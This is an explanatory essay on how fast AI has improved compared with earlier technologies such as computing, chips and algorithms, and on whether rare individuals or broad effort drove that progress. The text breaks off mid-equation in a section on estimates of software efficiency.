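# How fast AI has progressed compared with earlier technologies, and whether geniuses or general skill drove it

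## The two claims and how a rate of progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build systems that can do mental work, such as translating a text or writing a program. The field dates from the 1950s. Since about 2012, most of its advances have come from systems that learn from examples, whereas older systems followed rules a programmer wrote. People often make two claims about this history together. The speed claim is that AI has improved faster than earlier technologies did, on comparable measures. The people claim is that rare individuals account for more of the progress than the general body of practitioners does.

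Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, has voiced a version of each claim. In his essay *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He compared this with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a computer chip, which he put at a doubling every 18 months, and called the AI trend "unbelievably stronger". He was more equivocal about whether progress depends on a few exceptional people. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reported that technology firms were trying to hire away top researchers with enormous offers, one reportedly above $1 billion. Altman said the hope behind such offers is that a "medium-sized handful of people" can find the few algorithmic ideas still missing. In the same interview, he guessed that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people could do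 this kind of work, which is close to the opposite view.

Neither claim implies the other. A technology can improve quickly because ten brilliant people work on it, or because a hundred thousand competent people get better machines every year. One person can also contribute a great deal to a technology without much affecting the size of any leap. Grace (2020) gives the transatlantic telegraph as a possible example in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a survey for the research group AI Impacts. Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay the cable between 1857 and 1866, and Grace thinks his persistence may have brought the service forward by years. But without a cable, messages went by ship and took over a week, so the leap in speed would have been about as large whenever the cable came.

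A prediction about the shape of progress connects the two claims. If advances depend on rare insight, progress should be erratic and should suffer when particular people leave. If they depend on the amount of effort, adding researchers, money and machines should bring more improvement at a fairly regular pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) describes a regularity of this kind. The "time horizon" of AI systems is the length of task, measured in human working time, that they can complete about half the time. It has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has the computing power behind the systems.

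This is consistent with the effort story but only weak evidence for it. Two curves that both rise steadily will match whether or not one causes the other. Rare insights can also produce a smooth curve if there are enough of them. If big ideas arrive independently at an average of n a year, the yearly count typically differs from that average by a fraction of about 1/√n, which is half for four ideas a year and a tenth for a hundred. Money can buy exceptional people as well as machines, so a link between spending and progress does not show who was responsible for the progress.

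### Terms from AI research

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets their values. A computer runs the model on an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this a huge number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm is any step-by-step procedure, but in this field the word usually covers the design of the model and the rule for adjusting its parameters.

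Most current language models are trained in two stages, which Kaplan (2026) distinguishes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards the better attempts, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute generally makes a model more capable, but better algorithms or data can also improve it without more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a third of the compute is enough to reach the same capability, software efficiency has tripled. "Effective compute" is the efficiency gain multiplied by the compute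 actually used, so if a laboratory triples its efficiency and uses four times as many operations, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

The gain from an innovation may depend on the scale at which it is measured, which complicates any rate built on this definition. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

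Measured efficiency also depends on which training compute is counted. In distillation, engineers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. If only the small model's training is counted, efficiency has risen more than thirtyfold, but engineers had to train the large model first.

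### The rate formula

Let P₁ be the performance of a technology at time t₁ and P₂ its performance at a later time t₂, with time in years. The improvement rate is

g = ln(P₂/P₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying g by 100 gives log percent per year. For a cost, P is the amount of work a dollar buys, so that a falling cost counts as an improvement.

A quantity that doubles every two years grows 35 log percent a year, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and half of that is 0.347. The ordinary growth rate is e^g − 1, where g is the log rate as a decimal, which gives 41% here. A threefold gain each year is 110 log percent, since the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.099. At that rate, the cost of a fixed task halves in 0.693/1.099 years, or about 7.6 months.

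| Change | Log percent per year | Ordinary percent per year | Doubling time, or halving time for a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 35 | 41 | 24 months |
| Doubling every 18 months | 46 | 59 | 18 months |
| Doubling every year | 69 | 100 | 12 months |
| Threefold every year | 110 | 200 | 7.6 months |
| Tenfold every year | 230 | 900 | 3.6 months |

Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. A fourfold yearly increase in training compute (139 log percent) and a threefold yearly increase in software efficiency (110 log percent) add up to a yearly increase of 249 log percent in effective compute, which is the twelvefold increase described earlier. The ordinary percentage increases, 300 and 200, can't be added to get the combined increase.

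Altman's comparison is 230 log percent a year for AI against 46 for Moore's law, a ratio of five. The example he cites is faster than his rule. The price per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024, which over roughly 1.4 years comes to about 360 log percent a year, or 36-fold. Moore's law concerns the components on a chip, while Altman's figure concerns the price of using a product, so the two are not strictly comparable. A fairer test would compare the price of AI with the price of earlier technologies, including computation itself.

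The threefold figure is also a real estimate, but it covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) traces it to work by Ho and colleagues. For 2023 to 2025, the same analysis estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year, or 277 to 409 log percent, when reinforcement learning and other later training are included.

The formula is easy to abuse because it needs only two observations. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Annualised, that is a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million a year. Epoch AI doubts that the gap reflects software progress at all. The two laboratories had different methods at the same moment, and annualising a one-month gap exaggerated the difference. Longer spans and more data points make the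 estimate more reliable.

The formula also suits some trends better than others, because it gives a constant rate only when performance multiplies by the same factor each year, and many technologies do not behave like that. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rises by an average of 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s. A 16 mph gain in a year is 28 log percent when the record starts at 50 mph, but only 3 log percent when it starts at 500. A log rate would therefore show progress in airspeed slowing drastically, even though the record kept rising by the same average amount each year.

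### Inputs, fixed tasks and breadth

Applying the formula requires choosing P, and some of the candidates measure inputs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 92 log percent. Spending on compute grows fourfold a year at the AI company Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures are needed to test whether progress follows effort, but they don't measure progress on their own, because a company can spend four times as much and get very little for it.

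Other measures hold a task fixed and track how well a system does it or how few resources it uses. Examples include software efficiency, Altman's cost figure, and perplexity, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed as a metric for comparing AI developers. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had eight equally likely continuations to choose from. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the "loss".

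Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the values OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same material from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Since the loss is a logarithm, the formula converts these numbers directly into improvement rates for perplexity of 2 and 16 log percent a year, assuming natural logarithms. These rates are far below the 110 log percent for software efficiency, but they don't represent slow progress, because a small fall in loss can take many times the compute. The same models can therefore show a tiny rate on one scale and a huge one on the other. The speed claim needs the words "on comparable measures" because even rates that share a unit, such as those for perplexity and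 the price of light bulbs, may not be usefully comparable.

Measuring progress on a fixed task also misses improvements outside that task. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A laboratory could make a model far better at science or programming in that second stage without changing its pretraining loss.

Measures of breadth try to cover many abilities at once. They are built from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks stop being informative within years or even months, because the best models get nearly everything right. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues addressed this by fitting a statistical model that places the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Two models can then have comparable scores even if they were never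 tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 154 does not mean 10% more ability than a score of 140, and the ratio in the rate formula has no clear meaning. One can still compare the slope of the scores over different periods.

Even whether progress has sped up depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad index of this type, rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two years before. Growth in the time horizon sped up too, by 40% in 2024. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also looks at an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fits that index best, with no sign of acceleration. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that recent reinforcement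 learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

### The transatlantic flight of 1919

The choice of measure can change the measured rate of progress and even create an apparent leap where the underlying technology had none. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a clear example.

Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts the flight as a discontinuity worth 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

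A rough calculation shows where such a number comes from. The steamship Oregon crossed at 18.6 knots in 1884, and by 1909 the record was about 26 knots, a gain of about 0.3 knots a year. At that rate, the remaining 80 knots would have taken around 270 years. AI Impacts fits its own trend to the ship records and gets a larger figure. Both figures are large because they come from dividing a big jump in speed by a very small yearly gain.

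Aircraft speed made no such jump in 1919. The crossing was flown at 106 knots, or 122 miles per hour, and a racing plane had already reached 127 miles per hour in September 1913. Earlier planes lacked the range to cross. A nonstop crossing took about 1,600 miles, and the distance record was 24 miles in 1905, 628 in 1912 and 1,181 in 1914. Planes got faster throughout that time, but this couldn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly all the way across. The only discontinuity of more than ten years in the airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 came in 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record that was equal to 19 years of earlier progress.

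The crossing record is the speed of the best ship until aircraft range reaches 1,600 miles, and the speed of the best suitable plane after that. The record will therefore jump even if ship speed, plane speed and range all rise smoothly. The size of the jump depends on how much faster planes are than ships when they can first make the crossing. Grace compares this with a hypothetical case in which the Wright brothers' first plane had enough range in 1903. Its top speed of about 30 mph would have put it at most about six years ahead of the ship trend, which would not have been remarkable.

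Tests of AI often contain a threshold of this kind. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a system gets credit only if every step succeeds. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, finishes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 61% of the time. Someone who looks only at finished tasks would see the ability appear almost suddenly.

The leap in the crossing record was real, since travellers care about reaching Ireland in 16 hours and have little use for a fast plane that runs out of fuel halfway. But it does not show that the technology advanced suddenly, or that the advance depended on Alcock and Brown. The Daily Mail had offered a large cash prize for the crossing, and a number of competitors prepared to try once the war was over. Another crew had flown across a few weeks earlier, but they made stops and took more than ten days.

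## How fast earlier technologies and computing improved

Most technologies seem to improve by less than 25% a year, according to the broadest estimates, which cover nearly every technology with patents in the United States. Computing has improved much faster than that since the 1940s, though not before, and the cost of computation has fallen more slowly since about 2005. Algorithms improve at such different rates that an average means very little.

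### Predicted rates for 1,757 technologies

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 technology domains. A domain consists of things that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. For each one, they assume that performance grows as

Q(t) = Q₀ e^(k(t − t₀))

where Q₀ is the performance at a starting time t₀ and k is a constant. This k is the improvement rate g from the rate formula, so their percentages are log percents. Performance here means the record at each date. It is the best that anyone has achieved, which may be well ahead of what most people use.

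Only about 30 domains have records long enough for researchers to measure k directly, and these account for less than 15% of US patents. Singh and colleagues predicted the rates for the other domains from patent citations. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, and a patent is "central" if, roughly, many chains of citations run through it. In the measured domains, technologies whose patents cite very central patents tended to improve faster, possibly because they can borrow more from advances elsewhere. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) quotes an example from this research, in which better lasers were one of the main reasons microchip circuits shrank.

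*Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) found that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in the measured rates. The rest is unexplained, so the method's prediction for any single technology could be well off.

MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives the results of the version published in 2021. The slowest domain, mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, improves by 2% a year. The fastest, a class of systems for exchanging information over several channels, improves by 216% in log percent, or almost ninefold each year. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. The average is 19%, a doubling every 3.6 years, and robotics is close, at 18.5%. The number of patents in a domain did not predict its rate of improvement well.

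In the 2020 preprint, the top rate was 228.8%, for a different domain, the management of client-server networks. The highest and lowest rates evidently depend on details of the method, but the general pattern was the same in both versions.

The rate of improvement for computer chips is a natural benchmark, but MIT News gives it as 36.5% in one place and 42% in another. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* lists 36.5% for integrated chips, a figure from earlier work, and 42.6% for the domain of semiconductor devices. The 36.5% figure is the better one for chips and corresponds to a doubling every 1.9 years.

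The domains predicted to improve faster than chips are mostly in software and algorithms. These predictions are the hardest to trust because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, long-run performance measurements in software have "rarely, if ever, been made".

None of the predicted rates is negative either, although some technologies have become more expensive. Supply Side Liberal cites a comparison by the complexity researcher Doyne Farmer and his group, who found that solar power cost 0.1% as much per watt as it had 70 years earlier, a fall of about 10 log percent a year. Nuclear power became more expensive over the same period.

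### The cost of a calculation since 1850

Computing has a much better record. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and performance for 253 computing devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and compared them with a person calculating by hand.

Comparing computing speeds over time is difficult because a clerk with a pencil and a modern computer do very different work. Nordhaus's unit of computing power is the speed of someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. For machines made before about 1944, the main measure is how long they took to add, since nearly all commercial machines did nothing else. The first comparison between hand and machine comes from a test that the calculator manufacturer Burroughs published in 1909. A clerk took nine minutes to add some columns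 of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine, which was six times as fast.

For early electronic computers, Nordhaus uses formulas that combine the speed of calculation with the size of the memory and the length of the numbers the machine could handle. For recent machines, he uses benchmarks such as SPEC, which times a computer on a set of real programs, including file compression, chess and simulating air pollution. He then links these measures on one scale. On that scale, the VAX 11-780, which the industry adopted as its standard for one million instructions per second, is about 150 million times as fast as manual calculation.

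Errors could build up along such a chain. To check, Nordhaus's colleague Ray Fair ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index. The difference is trivial next to the total improvement. The check covers only addition and multiplication, though, and modern computers also do many things that no clerk could have done at any price. Nordhaus thinks an index based on modern tasks would show an even faster fall in cost.

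He estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. This averages 19 log percent a year, which happens to match the mean of the patent-based predictions. But nearly all of the fall came after 1945.

| Period | Fall in the cost of computation (log percent per year) | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | about 115 years |
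| 1945–55 | 45 | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | 43 | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | 36 | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 22 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 14 months |

The pre-1945 rate has a standard error of 1.0, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The early data are also poor, and estimates of some machines' performance differ by a factor of three. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) discusses another dataset in which computing per dollar grew tenfold every 20 years before the 1940s, or about 12 log percent a year. That is still far below most later rates.

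A 1946 contest in Tokyo illustrates how little mechanical calculation had achieved. The US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan competed against a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry. The abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, compared with 120 for the calculator operator, and won four of the five events. Nordhaus calculates that an abacus champion had about four and a half times the computing power of someone calculating by hand. An abacus user who had passed the lowest Japanese licensing examination was only about 10% faster than someone calculating by hand.

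Nordhaus's statistical test dates the change in trend to 1944, though it cannot distinguish that year from nearby years. Engineers were then replacing mechanical parts with electrical relays and vacuum tubes. The median machine in his data was 18 times as fast as manual calculation in 1900–39, about 1,700 times as fast in the 1940s and 118,000 times as fast in the 1950s. Improvement then stayed rapid, except for a slowdown in the 1970s that Nordhaus could not explain.

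These rates are fast on any measure, but the exact numbers depend heavily on the method. The US government's price index for computers fell by 23 log percent a year between 1969 and 2004, relative to general prices. Nordhaus's index fell by 50 to 58 log percent a year, depending on the years chosen. Part of the gap arises because government statisticians priced computers by their components, while Nordhaus priced the work they did. Another part arises because a computer's price also covers things that do not compute. In late 2005, an $809 personal computer contained a $218 processor, and the prices of disk drives, cases and pre-installed software were probably falling more slowly than the price of processing.

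Two performance tests can give different rates of improvement for the same machines. Nordhaus and a colleague looked at 30 personal computers that had scores on two common benchmarks. Over the same eleven months, performance per dollar rose at 24 log percent a year on one and 38 on the other. The publishers of the tests could not explain the difference. A gap of ten or so log points a year between two technologies is therefore not much evidence that one improved faster.

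### Moore's law and the slowdown since 2005

Moore's law is the best-known description of progress in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years, or 35 log percent a year. Altman's comparison with AI used the common version of the law, a doubling every 18 months. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore attributing that version to an Intel colleague, Dave House. House reasoned that if the number of components doubled every two years and the components also got faster, computer performance would double every 18 months, or grow by 46 log percent a year.

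The cost of a calculation had already been falling by more than 40 log percent a year for two decades when Moore made his 1965 observation about integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon. The earlier machines used vacuum tubes and then separate transistors. In Nordhaus's table, the cost fell faster in each of the two decades before 1965 than in either of the two decades after it. Moore's law was part of this longer trend, and chipmakers sustained it only by increasing their research effort.

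Performance can also grow faster than the number of components. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001, computing power grew about 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would imply. Dennard scaling was one reason that shrinking components helped so much. As transistors got smaller, each used less power, so engineers could fit more of them into the same area of a chip while using about the same total power and without overheating it.

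Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Heat then prevented manufacturers from making processors go through instructions faster, so they put several processing units, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help a lot when a job can be split into parts that run side by side, but little when each step has to wait for the one before.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. It combined SPEC results with chip prices and made separate estimates for ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs, which do many similar calculations at once, were designed for video but are now widely used for machine learning. Coyle and Hampton use base-10 logarithms, so the rates below are theirs multiplied by 2.303 to convert them to log percent.

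| Period | CPUs | GPUs | Mix of the two, weighted as in supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 45 | – | 44 |
| 2005–15 | 21 | 33 (from 2006) | 23 |
| 2015–22 | 3 | 19 | 14 |

The slowdown is large for ordinary processors, but results vary widely around the average of 3 log percent. On tests of how many tasks a system can finish in a given time, where extra cores help, the cost still fell by 10 to 12 log percent a year after 2015. On one test of how quickly a system can finish a single task, the cost rose by 14 log percent a year. Demand from AI and pandemic shortages may have contributed to that rise.

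How fast the cost of computation fell overall depends on how much weight GPUs get, and good data on their use don't exist. If GPUs grew from 1% of computing in 2006 to 5% by the end of the series, the cost fell by 4 log percent a year after 2015. If they grew to 50%, the cost fell by 19 log percent a year.

Other evidence points to a slowdown. AI Impacts found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the preceding quarter-century, or 58 log percent a year. In data from roughly 2011 to 2017, a tenfold gain took 10 to 16 years, or 14 to 23 log percent a year. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) reports that the cost per transistor tracked Moore's law fairly well from 2004 to 2012 and then began to level off, though chipmakers could still fit more transistors on a chip.

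The date of the slowdown is less clear. Coyle and Hampton date it to the mid-2010s in their working paper and deny that it came earlier, but the abstract of their published article gives 2010. Their CPU estimates show a marked slowing after 2005 on three of the four benchmarks. Whatever the date, computing has improved more slowly in the AI era than it did in the 1990s. A technology that improves at 46 log percent a year is well ahead of the hardware trend today, but would have been behind it in 1990.

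### Exponential, or faster than exponential?

The idea that each technology has its own rate of improvement assumes that the rate stays roughly constant, but the rates in Nordhaus's table appear to vary from decade to decade. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested the assumption on six series. Three track how much information a device can store in a given volume, how much a cable can carry, and how fast a machine can calculate. The other three track storage, transmission and calculation per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, and all six include only record-setting devices.

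If growth is exponential, the logarithm of performance rises along a straight line. Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves that includes this line as a special case, with a parameter λ that controls the shape. When λ is zero, growth is exponential. When λ is negative, growth speeds up, and the improvement rate at time t is

g(t) = 1 / (|λ| (T − t))

where T is the date at which the curve would become infinite. Suppose that |λ| is 0.1. The rate is then 10 log percent a year a century before T, 20 log percent fifty years before and 100 log percent ten years before. The estimates of λ were negative in all six series, by a statistically significant amount.

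Performance can't become infinite, so this trend has to break down before T. The data also don't establish that this is the right curve. Nagy and colleagues tried two alternatives: two exponentials joined at a break, which is how Nordhaus describes the 1940s, and a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The two joined exponentials scored best on five of the six series, even after a penalty for their extra parameters, but the differences were too small to show which curve is right. Nagy and colleagues could reject a single constant growth rate over the whole period.

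The choice between these curves matters a great deal for forecasts, because they almost coincide over the years with data but differ enormously a few decades later. Nagy and colleagues doubted that the acceleration could last, and cited an estimate that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. They also sensibly objected to the broken line, because if there can be two trends, there can be a third. The slowdown since 2005 looks rather like a third trend, at least for the cost of calculation.

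Singh and colleagues take a different view of technology in general. They cite work by François Lafond and Farmer, who also co-wrote the superexponential paper, that describes long-run trends as random walks around an exponential. Each year, the logarithm of performance rises by the constant k plus or minus a chance amount. Later years don't make up for a bad one, so progress can be slow or fast for long stretches even if the underlying rate never changes. On this account, the S-shaped curves often seen in a technology's history are short segments of a noisy exponential, and the flattening at the top doesn't last.

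Both findings may be partly right. A constant rate can be a good approximation for many technologies over a few decades, but it is not a law, since information technology over a century and a half is an exception.

An exponential trend also reveals little about its cause. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* describes a comparison of forecasting formulas in which the best performer was Wright's law, from 1936. It relates cost to experience instead of time:

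C = aX^(−b)

where C is the unit cost, X is the total number of units produced so far, and a and b are constants. If producers cut the cost by 20% each time total production doubles, b is 0.32. Now let total production grow exponentially at a rate r. The cost then falls exponentially at a rate b × r, so production growing at 30 log percent a year gives a fall of nearly 10. A researcher who looks only at dates and costs would see the generalised version of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially as time passes.

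When production changes abruptly, researchers can separate the effect of growing experience from that of a trend independent of it. Singh and colleagues cite a study of American military production in the Second World War, in which the two contributed about equally to the fall in costs. So the large increase in production did speed up improvement, but accounted for only part of it.

### Algorithms

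A better algorithm can solve the same problem in fewer steps on the same machine. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms in the family.

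How much a better algorithm speeds up sorting depends on how many items there are to sort. For n items, the number of steps grows in proportion to n² with a simple method and n log n with a better one. For a thousand items, that is about a million steps against 10,000, a hundredfold gain. For a million items, the gain is 50,000-fold. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM similarly varied with scale.

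The typical rate of progress therefore changes with the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Median improvement (ordinary percent per year) | Same, in log percent | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6 | 6 | 18% |
| 1 million | 15 | 14 | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28 | 25 | 43% |

The measure of hardware progress is the average growth in SPEC scores from 1978 to 2017. The median algorithm family would improve faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items.

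The median is not very informative, because the families fall into very different groups. Nearly half hardly improved, even on large problems. For some of these, the existing algorithm may already have been the best possible. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% (elevenfold) a year. Most of these were problems whose first solution took an exponential number of steps, until someone found one that took polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of n.

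One such problem is to arrange records in a search tree so that the average lookup is as quick as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method whose steps grow in proportion to n³, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced this to n log n. For 100 records, 2^100 steps would be about 10^30, while 100³ is a million, a difference that no foreseeable improvement in hardware could have made up.

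Sherry and Thompson point out that algorithms went for long periods without progress and then improved by a large step, while chips improved smoothly. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so a yearly rate is misleading. For example, a single thousandfold improvement in 50 years averages 15% a year, even though 49 of those years had no improvement.

These improvements have also become less frequent. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones, and both figures fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that many algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, that researchers had already made the easier discoveries, or that they had moved to methods that give approximate answers. If researchers did move to approximate methods, any progress they made there would not appear in the data, which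 cover only exact algorithms.

Slower growth in the number of steps may also be useless in practice. The fastest known methods for multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers) have so much fixed overhead that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them. To see whether this was common, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. This barely changed the estimated gains, so matrix multiplication seems to be an exception.

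The most cited example of algorithmic progress is linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest production schedule that meets all orders. In *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology described a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003, it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Citing the mathematician Martin Grötschel, the council attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. Over 15 years, that is 46 log percent a year for hardware and 71 for algorithms.

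Only part of the 43 million came from algorithms, though people sometimes quote it as if all of it did. The larger problem is that it is a single example, which became famous because the improvement was so large. The council concluded that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson object that the evidence for this came from linear solvers alone. Their own data support the objection, since 70% of algorithm families improved more slowly than hardware for problems with a million items.

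Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for MIRI, looked at how well programs performed in practice, in areas including chess, factoring large numbers and physics simulation. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that algorithms improved in small increments, so progress was fairly smooth on the scale of years. Sherry and Thompson measured something different, so her findings need not contradict theirs. Programmers can speed up a working program with many small changes that don't affect how the number of steps grows in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson would not count those changes.

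The 3-SAT problem shows how much the two kinds of progress can differ. Given n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, the task is to determine whether any combination of values satisfies every condition. Trying all combinations takes about 2^n steps. By the time of Grace's study, better algorithms had replaced the 2 with a smaller number, but n remained in the exponent.

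Programs for practical problems of this kind were still improving, and Grace found gains of 5 to 15% a year in competitions between them. Conversely, an exponent that grows more slowly than n would not guarantee a fast program. If the exponent were n/log₂ n, a problem with 1,000 variables would still take about 2^100 steps, which is more than any computer can carry out.

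## How fast AI has improved

By most estimates, AI since 2012 has improved faster than computing did in its best decade. But these estimates are far less precise than Nordhaus's figures for computing, and the lowest would put AI well behind. Researchers have measured how much compute developers use for training, how efficiently they use it, and what the finished models can do.

### Training compute

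*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated how many operations it took to train notable AI systems, going back to the 1950s. The number doubled every 17 to 29 months between 1959 and 2010, or by 29 to 49 log percent a year. That is roughly the pace of Moore's law, so researchers probably spent similar amounts on each system and got more computing for their money. After 2010, the number doubled about every six months, or by 139 log percent a year.

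Training compute has kept growing at close to that rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates growth at about fourfold a year over the last decade for the largest training runs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates about fivefold, or 161 log percent. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. Another five years of fivefold annual growth would make them about 3,000 times larger.

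Better chips account for less than a third of this growth. According to *From AGI to ASI*, computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year (41 log percent), while investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year (92 log percent). Epoch AI divides the growth differently and attributes about a third of it since 2018 to longer training runs. If developers stop lengthening their runs, compute could grow more slowly after 2027 unless they add chips faster.

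### Estimates of software efficiency

Nobody can observe software efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of estimating it to how economists measure productivity. Economists calculate how much output growth comes from extra labour and machines, and call the remainder productivity growth. In AI, software progress is the improvement in capability that extra compute does not explain. Any mistake about the amount of compute, or how much it helps, therefore distorts the estimate of software progress.

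The simpler of the two main methods is to draw a line through models of equal capability. A researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the required compute fell. If the first model to reach the level took 10^25 operations and one released a year later took 10^24, software efficiency rose tenfold in that year. Two models rarely score exactly the same, so each line covers a narrow range of capability, and it usually includes only a few models.

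In an early estimate from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 54 log percent a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes the same trend as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

The other method fits an equation to many models at once, relating their performance to their release dates and to the compute or data used to train them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites two such estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. In 2024, Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a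 halving every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 8.4-month estimate equals 99 log percent a year, which people usually round up to threefold, or 110 log percent. With updated data, the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raised the central estimate to about sixfold a year. It uses the equation

C = k ln F + b

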